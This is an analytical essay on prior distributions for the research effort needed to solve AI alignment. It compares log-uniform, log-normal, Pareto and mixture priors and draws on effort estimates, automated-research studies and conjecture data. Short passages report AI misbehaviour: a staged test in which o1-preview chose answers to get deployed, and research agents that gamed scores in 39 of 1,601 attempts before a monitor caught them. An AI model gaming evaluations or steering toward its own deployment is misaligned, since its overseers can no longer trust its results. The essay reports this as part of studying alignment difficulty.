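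Another way to set the upper endpoint, b, is to estimate how much effort the world could ever supply. If one in every thousand people alive today worked on alignment full-time for a century, that would be about 800 million researcher-years. Using this as b gives the next doubling a 6.1% chance. If AI systems multiplied that labour by a thousand, the chance would be 3.8%. A rough estimate of supply is good enough here, because even a thousandfold underestimate changes the result by less than a factor of two.

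The research effort needed to solve alignment, D, may exceed what people can supply. If D is 5 billion researcher-years and people can supply only 800 million, they will fail. A planner who cuts the prior off at 800 million and rescales the rest to 100% has assumed that the available labour is enough. She should keep some probability above the limit and count it as failure, along with any chance that alignment is impossible.

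Cotton-Barratt avoids naming b. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (2014), he asks for the probability p that a problem will be solved by the time total effort reaches some multiple of past effort, choosing a multiple that puts p between 20% and 80%. For nuclear fusion, he guessed 50% by 100 times past spending. For stopping most of the ageing processes in cells, he fixed p at 20% and looked for the multiple. Ten times past effort seemed too little and 10,000 times seemed more than enough, so he chose 300, roughly their geometric mean.

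If M is the multiple, spreading p evenly over the logarithm of effort gives each doubling a chance of

p ln 2 / ln M.

This comes to 7.5% for fusion and 2.4% for ageing. The b for a given pair of answers is b = zM^(1/p). The results below are for alignment, with 10,000 researcher-years spent and a multiple of 100.

| Chance of success by 1 million researcher-years | Upper endpoint b that this implies | Next doubling succeeds |
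|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 trillion | 3% |
| 50% | 100 million | 7.5% |
| 67% | 10 million | 10% |
| 80% | 3.2 million | 12% |

A useful question is whether a reachable increase in alignment research, such as a hundredfold, would probably be enough. People can discuss that, and the answer affects the decision. Hardly anyone has an opinion on whether b is 100 million or 100 trillion, and they don't need one, because raising b from the first to the second only lowers the chance that the next doubling of research solves alignment from 7.5% to 3%.

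Choosing the endpoints is still a judgement. Cotton-Barratt called the estimate for ageing "real head-scratching time", and said his earlier estimate of the value of ageing research was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable. The multiple can't account for much of that gap, since cutting it from 300 to 10 would raise the answer only about two and a half times. He also meant the simple formula for problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two. Alignment may be one of these, but the formula is unsuitable for anyone who thinks a solution is centuries away.

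### Being unsure of b

A planner who can't choose a value of b can spread her belief over several. Suppose she keeps a at 1,000 and thinks b is equally likely to be 1 million, 10 million or 100 million. If b is 1 million, the range covers three orders of magnitude, each with a probability of one third. If b is 10 million, it covers four, each with a probability of one quarter, and if b is 100 million, it covers five, each with a probability of one fifth. Her prior is the average of these three distributions.

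| D in researcher-years | b known to be 10 million | b uncertain, at the outset | b uncertain, after 10,000 without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 25% | 26% | 0% |
| 10,000–100,000 | 25% | 26% | 35% |
| 100,000–1 million | 25% | 26% | 35% |
| 1 million–10 million | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 10 million–100 million | 0% | 7% | 9% |

The prior is flat up to 1 million and then tapers, because all three boxes include the lower orders of magnitude but only one reaches the top. Any doubt about b has this effect, because above the lowest value b might have, the density on a logarithmic scale can only stay level or fall. A prior that reflects doubt about b therefore can't be log-uniform over its whole range.

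The change hardly matters for the next few years of funding. The next doubling now has a 10.6% chance of success, compared with 10% when b is fixed at 10 million. Adding 1 billion as a fourth equally likely value of b lowers this to 9.4%. The planner also picked these values by hand, but each further round of doubt about them changes the answer less than the original choice did.

The taper also makes the prior respond more sensibly to failure. After 5 million researcher-years without success, the chance of success in the next doubling of effort is 40% instead of 100%, because the planner can conclude that b is probably 100 million. The lower endpoint matters again, since it affects how strongly early failure counts against the smaller values of b, but the effect is tiny. Moving a from 100 to 5,000 raises the chance of solving alignment by 100,000 researcher-years from 34.9% to 35.8%.

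Doubt about the lower endpoint, a, makes the prior slope at that end too. The planner who gave 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% to the four orders of magnitude could have reached exactly those percentages by giving 80% probability to a box from 1,000 to 10 million and 20% to a box from 10,000 to 1 million.

The same construction can produce priors that look much less like a box. Any curve with a single peak on the logarithmic scale, such as a bell curve, can be cut into thin horizontal slices, each of which is a box with its own a and b. So someone who says her prior is log-uniform but she is unsure of the endpoints has said almost nothing about its shape.

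## What the structure of alignment implies

A planner might choose the prior's shape by looking at alignment itself. People know that the problem is still unsolved after about 10,000 researcher-years, but they also know which failures current models show, which techniques reduce them, and roughly how much work some other hard projects took. A prior that is flat on a log scale between two endpoints uses none of this additional information. The objection is that using it would give the prior a different shape.

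### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the best-known picture of how hard alignment might be, a line running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley put numbers on the three middle labels, using rough estimates from Claude. He took "steam engine" to mean the work of making steam engines safe, and "Apollo" to mean all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings.

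| Project | Person-years | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Boiler inspectors, 10,000–20,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | NASA and Apollo, 3.2–3.6 million |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 6,000–60,000 | 3,000–6,000 so far, the rest a guess |

Dearnaley then asked how far each project had got after about 10,000 person-years. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s and was nearly complete. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when engineers in the United States had fired most of their captured German V-2s and were designing an improved version. He judges alignment to be less complete than steam-engine safety was and further along than rocketry was, so he expects D to lie between the values for those two projects. His argument uses partial progress as evidence, which the threshold model cannot take into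 account.

The evidence changes the log-uniform prior only a little. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, that prior already gives a 68% chance that D lies between 30,000 and 3.3 million, with 16% on either side. Suppose the planner raises the 68% to 80% because of Dearnaley's comparison, leaving 10% on either side. Her chance of success in the next doubling of effort falls from 10% to 6.3%. Reaching 40,000 researcher-years by the deadline instead of 25,000 now raises her chance of success by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 before.

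The lower mark is also less firm than it looks, because Dearnaley's estimate includes boiler inspectors. D counts quality-adjusted researcher-years, and a funder would not trade a year of research for a year of boiler inspection. Without the inspectors, the rest of the estimate comes to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years. By that measure, alignment has already had more research than steam-engine safety did, so the planner learns nothing from "harder than the steam engine" that she didn't already know from the lack of success.

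Dearnaley also offers a gut feeling that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding laborious detail work. With 10,000 researcher-years spent so far, the total would be 100,000 or 50,000. This range is much narrower than the comparison supports, since the two completed projects differ by about two orders of magnitude. If the threshold model used these totals, neither of his growth paths would reach a solution within five years.

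The P versus NP row has a different problem. Olah placed it beyond Apollo, but its range lies about two orders of magnitude below Apollo and contains the whole range for steam-engine safety. The upper figure is uncertain, because it in effect assumes that mathematicians have done only a tenth of the work needed, but it would have to be sixty times higher to match Apollo. Dearnaley concludes that past Apollo the line tracks how far a problem depends on a change of paradigm, which a government can't bring about by hiring people, rather than how much effort it needs. Few mathematicians are both able and willing to work on P versus NP, so the work is slow even if the total effort needed is modest.

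A planner who moves her belief to the right on Olah's line therefore has no reason to move it toward higher values of D. If she thinks alignment resembles P versus NP, she should doubt that most of the 10,000 researcher-years went toward the solution and that larger budgets would help much. She could still think that the right few people need only 20,000 more researcher-years. Dearnaley finds this picture a little implausible, because safety work in most fields adds precautions in layers and patches what gets through, though he allows that one essential layer might need a new idea.

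### Ten levels without distances

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides Olah's line into levels according to which technique would be enough. At level 1, models behave well by default. Training on feedback from people is enough at level 2, and level 3 adds feedback from other AI systems. Levels 4 and 5 require ways to supervise work that unaided humans can't judge, and at level 5 AI systems do some of the research. Level 6 adds tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and level 7 requires experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain. Level 8 requires a theory worked out in advance, level 9 requires an alternative to deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

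The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them. Giving each level an equal chance therefore doesn't determine a prior over D. It would give roughly the log-uniform prior if each step from level 1 to level 9 multiplied the total effort by about 3.2, since eight such steps make a factor of 10,000.

But the essay suggests, as a rough impression, that there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. If, for illustration, each of these jumps multiplies the effort by 30 and the other six steps share the rest of the range equally, level 5 takes about 5,000 researcher-years and level 6 about 150,000. A planner who believed this would see no chance of success in the next three doublings, and her prior would not be flat even locally. No one has measured the jumps, so her uncertainty about their size would put some probability in the gap,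 but she would have to be very uncertain to remove it.

Even the ranking is tentative, since the essay says that tools for inspecting models might be easier to develop than good supervision, although they are higher on the scale. The essay also assumes that later techniques build on earlier ones, so work at level 3 would still contribute if the solution is at level 6.

That assumption fails near the top of the scale. According to the follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, weaker systems at levels 8 to 10 are no longer useful models of stronger ones, and techniques that worked on the weaker systems can give an illusion of progress. Most of the 10,000 researcher-years would then contribute little to a solution, and their failure to produce one would not be evidence that the necessary theory is hard to find. How models misbehave could show the planner which level she faces, but this evidence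 is hard to interpret when testers stage the misbehaviour. In one such test, OpenAI's o1-preview was prompted to put one goal above everything and chose its answers to get deployed. The follow-up regards this result as only limited evidence about how hard alignment will be in practice.

### Parts that must all work, and routes of which one is enough

The planner can also ask how the parts of the problem fit together. Suppose that alignment has three parts whose difficulties are independent and each log-uniform between a = 1,000 and b = 10 million researcher-years. The chance u that a given part needs no more than z researcher-years is then ln(z/a)/ln(b/a), as for a single problem.

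If a solution requires all three parts, the work ends when the hardest one is solved, and that part needs no more than z with probability u³. If any one of the three is enough, the work ends when the easiest is solved, and that part needs no more than z with probability 1 − (1 − u)³.

| Researcher-years | One problem | Hardest of three parts | Easiest of three routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–10,000 | 25% | 2% | 58% |
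| 10,000–100,000 | 25% | 11% | 30% |
| 100,000–1 million | 25% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 million–10 million | 25% | 58% | 2% |

The probability that all three parts stay below 1 million is (3/4)³, or 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one lies in the top order of magnitude. If any one of three routes would be enough, there is likewise a 58% chance that the easiest lies in the bottom order of magnitude. A planner who is completely ignorant about each piece therefore ends up with a steep prior for the whole problem, weighted toward high effort if all the parts are needed and toward low effort if any one route is enough.

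If all three parts are necessary, D is the sum of their difficulties, which matters more than most choices of endpoint. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the chance that the next doubling completes all three is about 1.4%, compared with 10% for a single problem. The planner would have to raise the upper endpoint b to about 10²⁵ researcher-years to get a figure that low from the log-uniform prior.

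Splitting effort wastes no work when every part is necessary, since researchers would have to do all of it anyway. With three alternative routes, two thirds of the effort goes to routes that turn out not to matter. If researchers divide the work equally, D is three times the difficulty of the easiest route, which moves the whole distribution up by about half an order of magnitude. Even so, the next doubling has a 24% chance of success. For someone who can't tell the routes apart, splitting usually still gives a better chance of success. By 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of a solution is 34% if three routes each get a third of the effort, against 25% if one route gets all of it. Below a total of about 5,500 researcher-years, concentrating on one route does better.

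Correlation between the pieces weakens the slope. If all three were equally hard, each order of magnitude would again have a 25% probability. If the planner gives this case a 50% chance and otherwise treats the pieces as independent, the probability that the hardest piece lies in the top order of magnitude is 41%, compared with 58% under full independence. Some correlation is likely in alignment. For example, if capable models tend to hide their aims, both supervising them and reading their internal workings become harder.

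Alignment probably combines both kinds of structure, with several research programmes that might succeed, each needing several things to go right. If there are three independent routes with three necessary parts each, and every part has a flat prior over the four orders of magnitude, the probabilities that the total falls in each order, from lowest to highest, are 5%, 28%, 48% and 19%. These figures ignore the extra effort from splitting work across routes and from adding up the parts of each route. The distribution has a hump because a very low total requires three easy parts on the same route, and a very high total requires a hard part on every route.

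### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt argues from the structure of a research field, rather than from ignorance, that each doubling of effort brings roughly the same benefit. He assumes that the difficulties of the field's problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about as many problems as the last, so researchers who take the easiest problems first get about the same benefit from each one but need ten times as much effort.

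The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose which problems to work on. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if they always pick the problem with the best ratio of benefit to effort, and a somewhat flatter one if they know nothing and work on everything at once. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Researchers who work on all of them in parallel have solved 58 after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000. If returns were logarithmic, the value of an extra unit would halve between these two points, but it falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because the effort is split among the few problems that are left. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9. He suspects that this departure from logarithmic returns is mostly an artefact, since real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow.

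Progress may also follow a different pattern early in a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. If alignment is still young and progress follows the same pattern, each doubling of effort brings about 1.4 times the benefit of the previous one. Cotton-Barratt says it is unclear whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

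This reasoning still assumes that each solved problem has value by itself, so it applies to the part of alignment research that makes today's systems steadily safer, but not to a final goal that requires every problem to be solved.

### Whether researchers add up

All of these calculations treat effort as one quantity. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims that alignment researchers' efforts can't simply be added together, because talented newcomers tend to start their own research directions instead of speeding up existing ones. If so, a team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time, and the field would need many years of sequential work whatever its budget.

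Even if he is right about newcomers, they aren't necessarily wasted. Suppose three independent routes have each had 3,333 researcher-years of work without success. Another 10,000 researcher-years spread over the same three routes has a 24% chance of producing a solution. Spread over three new routes with the same prior for each, it has a 34% chance, because the solutions that would need the least work haven't been ruled out there. This advantage disappears if the routes share a common difficulty, so that when one fails at 3,333 researcher-years, all of them would. Taking three new routes to that point would then achieve nothing, while continuing the old ones would still have a 9% chance of success.

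Dearnaley describes safety as layers of precautions, which suggests another reply to Soares. Checking, testing and patching are easy to divide among many people, and they made up most of the work in both steam-engine safety and Apollo. Soares's claim fits the search for a central idea better than the work that follows.

How much extra researchers add to the field's output matters considerably to anyone with a deadline. Suppose a workforce four times as large gets only twice as much done in a year, and that this has been true throughout the field's history. Growing headcount by 50% a year instead of 20% would then bring the field to about 18,000 effective researcher-years after five years instead of 16,000. This would raise the chance of success by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.8 if output grew in proportion to headcount. The difference comes from how much effort a given number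 of people supplies, so the planner's prior over D need not change.

### Bad approaches and hard problems

In the example with three routes, the value of starting a new one depended on why the old ones had failed. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds an economic model around this ambiguity. A researcher can pay a fixed cost to think of a new approach, which is valid with some probability ν and otherwise flawed. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. Work on a valid one succeeds at a constant rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy than if it is hard. The researcher can't observe either fact. The chance of putting effort K into one approach without success is

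1 − ν + ν e^(−λK).

In the threshold model, every year of failure is evidence that the problem is harder. In Wu's model, failure can first raise the probability that the problem is hard and then lower it. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid, the problem has an even chance of being hard, and a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. As work on a single approach continues without success, the researcher's probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to nearly 55%, then falls to 53% after two units of effort and almost exactly 50% after five. By then she is nearly certain that the approach was flawed, and a flawed approach would fail whether the problem was easy or hard.

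A planner who thinks that alignment researchers have mostly pursued a few mistaken approaches should treat the 10,000 researcher-years already spent as evidence that those approaches don't work. That effort is much weaker evidence about how much work a valid approach would need, so it would be a mistake to rule out that such an approach could succeed with less than 10,000 researcher-years devoted to it.

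Wu also works out how the researcher should behave. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, she gives each approach a fixed amount of effort and never returns to one she has left. If she doesn't know, failure on a second approach makes her think the problem is hard. Her failure on the first is then weaker evidence against that approach, so she goes back to it. In one of Wu's examples, she works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time, on the second for another 1.06, on both until 2.25, and only then looks for a third. She also gives her approaches more effort each time before moving on. She never stops looking for new approaches if hard problems are only slow to solve, but she eventually stops if they are impossible.

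Wu's model does not directly support the log-uniform prior. In a version with very many small approaches and a known difficulty, the best policy is to keep opening new approaches at a steady pace. Success then has the same chance in each researcher-year, not in each doubling of total effort. Luck in the search spreads the middle 80% of the probability for D over a factor of 22, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. To get a log-uniform prior over four orders of magnitude, the planner must also be uncertain about the success rate itself over a similar range, and the model leaves the planner to supply that uncertainty.

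D depends on how people organise the search. Wu finds that when a funder takes part of the reward and the researcher bears the private cost of new ideas, the researcher explores too few approaches and stays with each for too long, so the same problem takes longer to solve. If alignment researchers face similar incentives, for instance because established lines of work are easier to publish, changing how funders reward them could lower D even if nobody learned anything new about alignment.

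### Automated researchers

The choice of units for measuring research effort becomes urgent when AI systems do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models for about half an hour at a time, and shared their results. Each method's score was its improvement on three to five public tests, and the evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

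The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, that is about $130 for a team of five, excluding training hardware, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

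Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the agents' score directly with the human researchers' score. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. A funder who used only these figures to set the exchange rate would credit the agents with a great many researcher-years, probably too many. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. Sharing results apparently did, since agents that could read one another's findings closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score on flattery and agents that could not closed 17%, although each condition had only one run. This difference is slight evidence against Soares's claim, but only for artificial researchers on a measurable task.

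The larger limit is that each of these failures already had a test. When a failure is new or rare, agents have no test to improve against. Some failures may appear only over days of work by a capable system, which would make each experiment far slower. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping for a lucky score. The monitor caught these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

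Results are weaker on less well-defined work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the research questions behind two papers. The papers' original authors were impressed by the agents' literature review and their use of hundreds of hours of computing time, and found some minor results interesting. But the agents didn't substantively answer the questions, and they committed too early to unpromising approaches. In Wu's terms, they were better at working on an approach than at deciding when to look for another.

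A single exchange rate can therefore mislead. Suppose alignment has a part that tests can score and a part that they can't, and a solution needs both. People have already put 10,000 researcher-years into the second part. AI systems then do 990,000 researcher-years of work on the first part, while people add another 10,000 to the second. Total effort rises from 10,000 to about 1 million researcher-years, for which the log-uniform prior gives a 67% chance of success. But effort on the second part has only doubled, and a log-uniform prior on that part alone gives a chance of no more than 10%. For planning, it is better to track effort on the part that is hardest to automate.

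### A prior before the evidence

Defenders of the log-uniform prior can answer that none of this contradicts it, because a prior comes before the evidence. A planner can start with a 25% probability for each order of magnitude, then update on Dearnaley's comparisons, the behaviour of current models and the results of automated research.

The defence is sound for evidence of this kind. Raising the probability that D lies between steam-engine safety and Apollo from 68% to 80% requires evidence only 1.9 times as likely if D is in that range as if it is outside. Someone could reasonably find Dearnaley's comparison that strong, and the final answer would still depend heavily on the flat prior. But the planner must still update. If she uses the flat prior in 2026 for a decision about 2026, she is treating all evidence except the lack of a solution as worthless.

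The defence is weaker against the argument about parts and routes, which involves no new data. A planner who is log-uniform about each of three independent parts can't also be log-uniform about the whole. She has to choose whether to apply the log-uniform prior to the parts or to the whole, and the rule of spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude doesn't settle the choice, because it applies equally well to both.

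She can claim not to know the structure itself. Suppose she thinks alignment is equally likely to be a single problem, three necessary parts or three alternative routes. The slopes then nearly cancel, and the next doubling has a 10.2% chance of success, almost the same as under the log-uniform prior. They nearly cancel because she gives necessary parts and alternative routes equal weight. If she instead gives necessary parts 70%, a single problem 20% and alternative routes 10%, the chance falls to 4.4%. People who think safety requires many things to go right at once hold roughly this view, and for them the log-uniform prior overstates the chance of success in the next few years by a factor of more than two.

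## Log-normal, Pareto and mixture priors compared

The main alternatives to the log-uniform prior are a log-normal distribution, a Pareto distribution and a mixture of several distributions. A planner can set any of them so that the next doubling of effort has roughly a 10% chance of success, as it does under the log-uniform prior. They differ much more in how much probability they leave for a required effort D above 10 million researcher-years, or for a problem that nobody can solve.

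### Log-normal: many factors multiplied together

A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve in ln D with mean μ and standard deviation σ, has the density

exp(−(ln D − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (D σ √(2π)).

The usual argument for a log-normal prior is that D is the product of many uncertain factors. D might be the number of questions a solution has to answer, times the approaches researchers try per question, times the researcher-years per approach, times an allowance for work they have to redo. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the distribution of a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve. If these four factors are independent and each has a standard deviation of about a factor of four, the standard deviation of D is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, close to the spread of the log-uniform prior in the running example.

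Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) assumes a log-normal distribution for both the safety spending needed to avert a catastrophe and the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dickens likes that this distribution allows a median to be wrong by a factor of ten. If the median wait for AGI is 30 years, an exponential distribution gives only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the wait exceeds 300 years, while a log-normal can easily give 5%.

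A log-normal prior with a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300 implies a 99.95% chance by the year 5000. Dickens gives this figure as 99.995%, which doesn't match the formula. A Pareto distribution through the same two points leaves about a 0.5% chance that AGI takes longer, ten times the log-normal's 0.05%.

The main objection to the log-normal is its thin tail. The bell curve is a good approximation near the middle when the factors are numerous and independent, but a poor one in the tail if a single factor can be enormous or if one underlying difficulty makes all of them large together. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, a log-normal with the same logarithmic mean and variance as the log-uniform prior gives D a 1-in-3,000 chance of exceeding a billion researcher-years. Few planners would defend that figure, which comes from fitting a curve to their views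 about the middle, if asked about it directly.

### Pareto: the same chance at every doubling

Under a Pareto distribution, if D exceeds z, the chance that it also exceeds some larger amount y is

(z/y)^α.

A Pareto prior has density proportional to 1/D^(1+α), where D is the total effort needed and α > 0, so it needs no upper endpoint. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed.

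Fallenstein and Mennen proposed the shape for predicting a different unknown, the time when people would have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI. They compared this to an aircraft starting to taxi toward the runway. The corresponding event in alignment would be the appearance of a plan that experts trust, which could happen well before the field had done D researcher-years of work.

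Besides the argument from dimensions, they argue from stable distributions, which keep their form when independent copies are added together. All of these except the normal distribution have power-law tails. If alignment consists of many independent pieces whose sizes vary widely enough, the total effort will have a power-law tail too.

Another argument starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial after n failures and no successes. Suppose that solutions arrive at a constant rate λ per researcher-year, but nobody knows λ. The chance of no success by y is e^(−λy). If the planner weights each possible rate by λ^(α−1), the total weight left after y researcher-years of failure is

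∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−λy) dλ = Γ(α) / y^α,

where the integral runs over all positive rates and Γ(α) is a constant. Dividing the weight left at y by the weight left at z gives (z/y)^α, which is the Pareto formula. Failure counts most heavily against high rates, so the estimated chance per researcher-year keeps falling.

The derivation works for any positive alpha, and choosing one is the main difficulty:

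| Alpha | Next doubling succeeds | Solved by 1 million, after 10,000 without success | D above 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 21% | 71% |
| 0.15 | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 75% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 90% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 0.1% |

Laplace's rule weights all rates equally, which gives an alpha of 1 and a 50% chance for the next doubling. Jeffreys' rule for such trials gives an alpha of 0.5 and a 29% chance. Both rules are meant to express ignorance, but their probabilities differ from each other and from the 10% in the running example. An alpha of 0.15 reproduces that 10% only because it was chosen to do so.

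The published forecasts don't determine alpha either. An AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen reports a 13% chance of taxiing within 30 years and a 20% chance between 40 and 90 years out. No Pareto distribution gives both figures. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that taxiing begins in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls over time, so a 13% chance in the first 30 years implies less than an 18% chance between years 40 and 90.

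MIRI's *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, quotes the paper's practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution puts "much greater emphasis" on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. In the running example, a Pareto distribution needs an alpha of 0.2 to match the log-uniform prior's current median of 316,000 researcher-years. It then gives a 13% chance that the next doubling of research effort solves alignment, compared with 10% under the log-uniform prior. The Pareto does favour short-term strategies more, but the "much greater emphasis" comes from comparing it with something like a normal distribution on a linear scale, which nobody who is uncertain by four orders of magnitude would use.

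### Mixtures, and the chance that nobody can solve it

A mixture prior is a weighted average of several distributions. The simplest one for alignment puts some weight w on the problem being impossible and spreads the rest over finite values of D. If S is the chance of failure so far in the solvable cases, the weight on impossible becomes

w / (w + (1 − w)S).

If a prior gives 20% to alignment being impossible and spreads the other 80% log-uniformly over the four orders of magnitude, the probability of impossibility rises to 25% after 10,000 researcher-years without success and to 50% after 1 million. Reserving the 20% for values above the upper endpoint instead gives the same numbers, but the two priors have different implications for planning. More time and labour would help if D is 50 million researcher-years, but if alignment is impossible, the only thing that would help is never to build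 superintelligent agents.

A planner can also give each kind of problem its own component. Suppose she puts 60% on an easy kind, log-uniform between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, 20% on a hard kind, log-uniform between 100,000 and 10 million, and 20% on the problem being impossible. If 10,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, an easy problem would have had a 50% chance of being solved by now, so the weight on the easy kind falls to 43% and the other two rise to 29% each. The next doubling of total effort then has a 13% chance of success.

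A mixture prior is a natural way to include views about the problem's structure, but the form itself predicts almost nothing. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any curve, so its predictions depend on the weights. Tom Davidson, who wrote Coefficient Giving's report on AI timelines, assigns a 10% to 20% probability to AGI being impossible and says he set such weights by intuition. A planner also can't tell from failure whether the problem is impossible or only far beyond her reach, because the record would be the same in either case.

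Some people think problems are mostly either very easy or very hard, because a person either has the right mental tools for a problem and solves it quickly, or lacks them and never does. For alignment, someone with this view might put 45% on the lowest order of magnitude of effort, 45% on the highest and 5% on each of the two between. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, they would put 82% on the range above 1 million and give the next doubling of effort only a 2.7% chance of success. The lack of success so far is worse news under this prior than under any other in this comparison.

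*Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) reports an extreme case of the pattern. An automatic prover settled 89,145 of 97,727 small logical formulas, or 91%, in a single step, while a few needed long proofs. But hardly any of these formulas would count as research problems, because people use that term for questions that quick attempts have already failed to answer.

Accepting that people will never solve some problems adds a lump of probability at "never" but leaves the shape of the rest of the curve unchanged, so it also gives no reason to assign little probability to the middle. People may solve a problem only after a very long time, as they acquire new tools. The Romans already linked malaria to bad air, but nobody showed that mosquitoes carry it until the 1890s. The argument about mental tools is also weaker for a research field, which can train its members and recruit others,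 than for one person thinking alone.

### The four priors after 10,000 researcher-years

The table compares the running example's log-uniform prior with a log-normal of the same logarithmic mean and variance, a Pareto with an alpha of 0.15, and the mixture with a 20% prior weight on alignment being impossible. All four are updated on 10,000 researcher-years without success.

| Prior | Next doubling | By 100,000 | By 1 million | Beyond 10 million, or never |
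|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 10% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Log-normal | 10% | 38% | 76% | 5% |
| Pareto | 10% | 29% | 50% | 35% |
| Mixture | 7.5% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first three priors give about the same probability for the next doubling and are still within nine percentage points of one another at 100,000. Beyond 10 million, their probabilities range from zero to more than a third. The mixture is lower from the start because it now puts a quarter of its probability on no amount of research being enough.

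The funder's choice between reaching 25,000 and 40,000 researcher-years by the deadline depends only on how much probability the prior puts between those totals. The extra work adds 8.0 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment under the log-normal, 6.8 under the log-uniform, 5.9 under the Pareto and 5.1 under the mixture. If she needs a gain of five points, she should go ahead under any of them. The comparison between early and late deadlines depends only slightly more on the choice of prior. Judged in advance, an extra researcher-year at 25,000 is worth 9 times as much as one at 250,000 under the log-normal, 10 times under the log-uniform and the mixture, and 14 times under the Pareto.

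The priors' estimates would differ widely later. After 1 million researcher-years without success, the chance of solving alignment in the next doubling of effort is 33% under the log-normal and 30% under the log-uniform, but 15% under the mixture and still 10% under the Pareto. Researchers using either of the first two would think they were close to a solution. Dickens notes that under a log-normal, people expect to need more additional time the longer they go without success. The remaining effort does grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks relative to the work already done. The median total falls from 19 times the effort already spent at 10,000 researcher-years to about 3 times at 1 million.

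### What a better fit could mean

These priors can't be compared by fitting them to a set of data, because alignment has only one D, and all anyone has observed about it is that it seems to exceed 10,000. The prior probability of that outcome was 81% under the log-normal, 80% under the mixture, 75% under the log-uniform, and 71% under the Pareto if it starts at 1,000. The observation therefore favours the log-normal over the Pareto by a ratio of 1.14, which is very weak evidence.

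Even solving alignment would barely help in choosing between the log-normal and the Pareto. If researchers solved it after 200,000 researcher-years, the result would favour the log-normal by only about two to one, so someone who preferred the Pareto for other reasons could reasonably still prefer it for the next problem.

One alternative is to ask which prior best describes what a planner believes after she has seen its consequences. Many people would reject the log-uniform prior on this test because it assigns no probability to D being above 10 million, and some would reject the Pareto because it assigns 35%. However, the test measures the planner's judgement, so two careful people can choose different priors. Another alternative is to ask which distribution has described the difficulty of similar problems, which requires a class of problems and a record of how they turned out.

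### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best such records, because conjectures and their proofs have dates. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists several examples. The Adams conjecture took 8 years to prove, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, estimated how the share of unresolved conjectures falls with age, using a list from Wikipedia and a method that accounts for those still open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits closely, so each open conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being resolved each year.

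Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 of them resolved. They found that an exponential distribution with a rate of 1% a year fit the data adequately, and that a log-normal with a median of 67 years and two other distributions fit about equally well. They concluded that there was too little data to choose between the four distributions.

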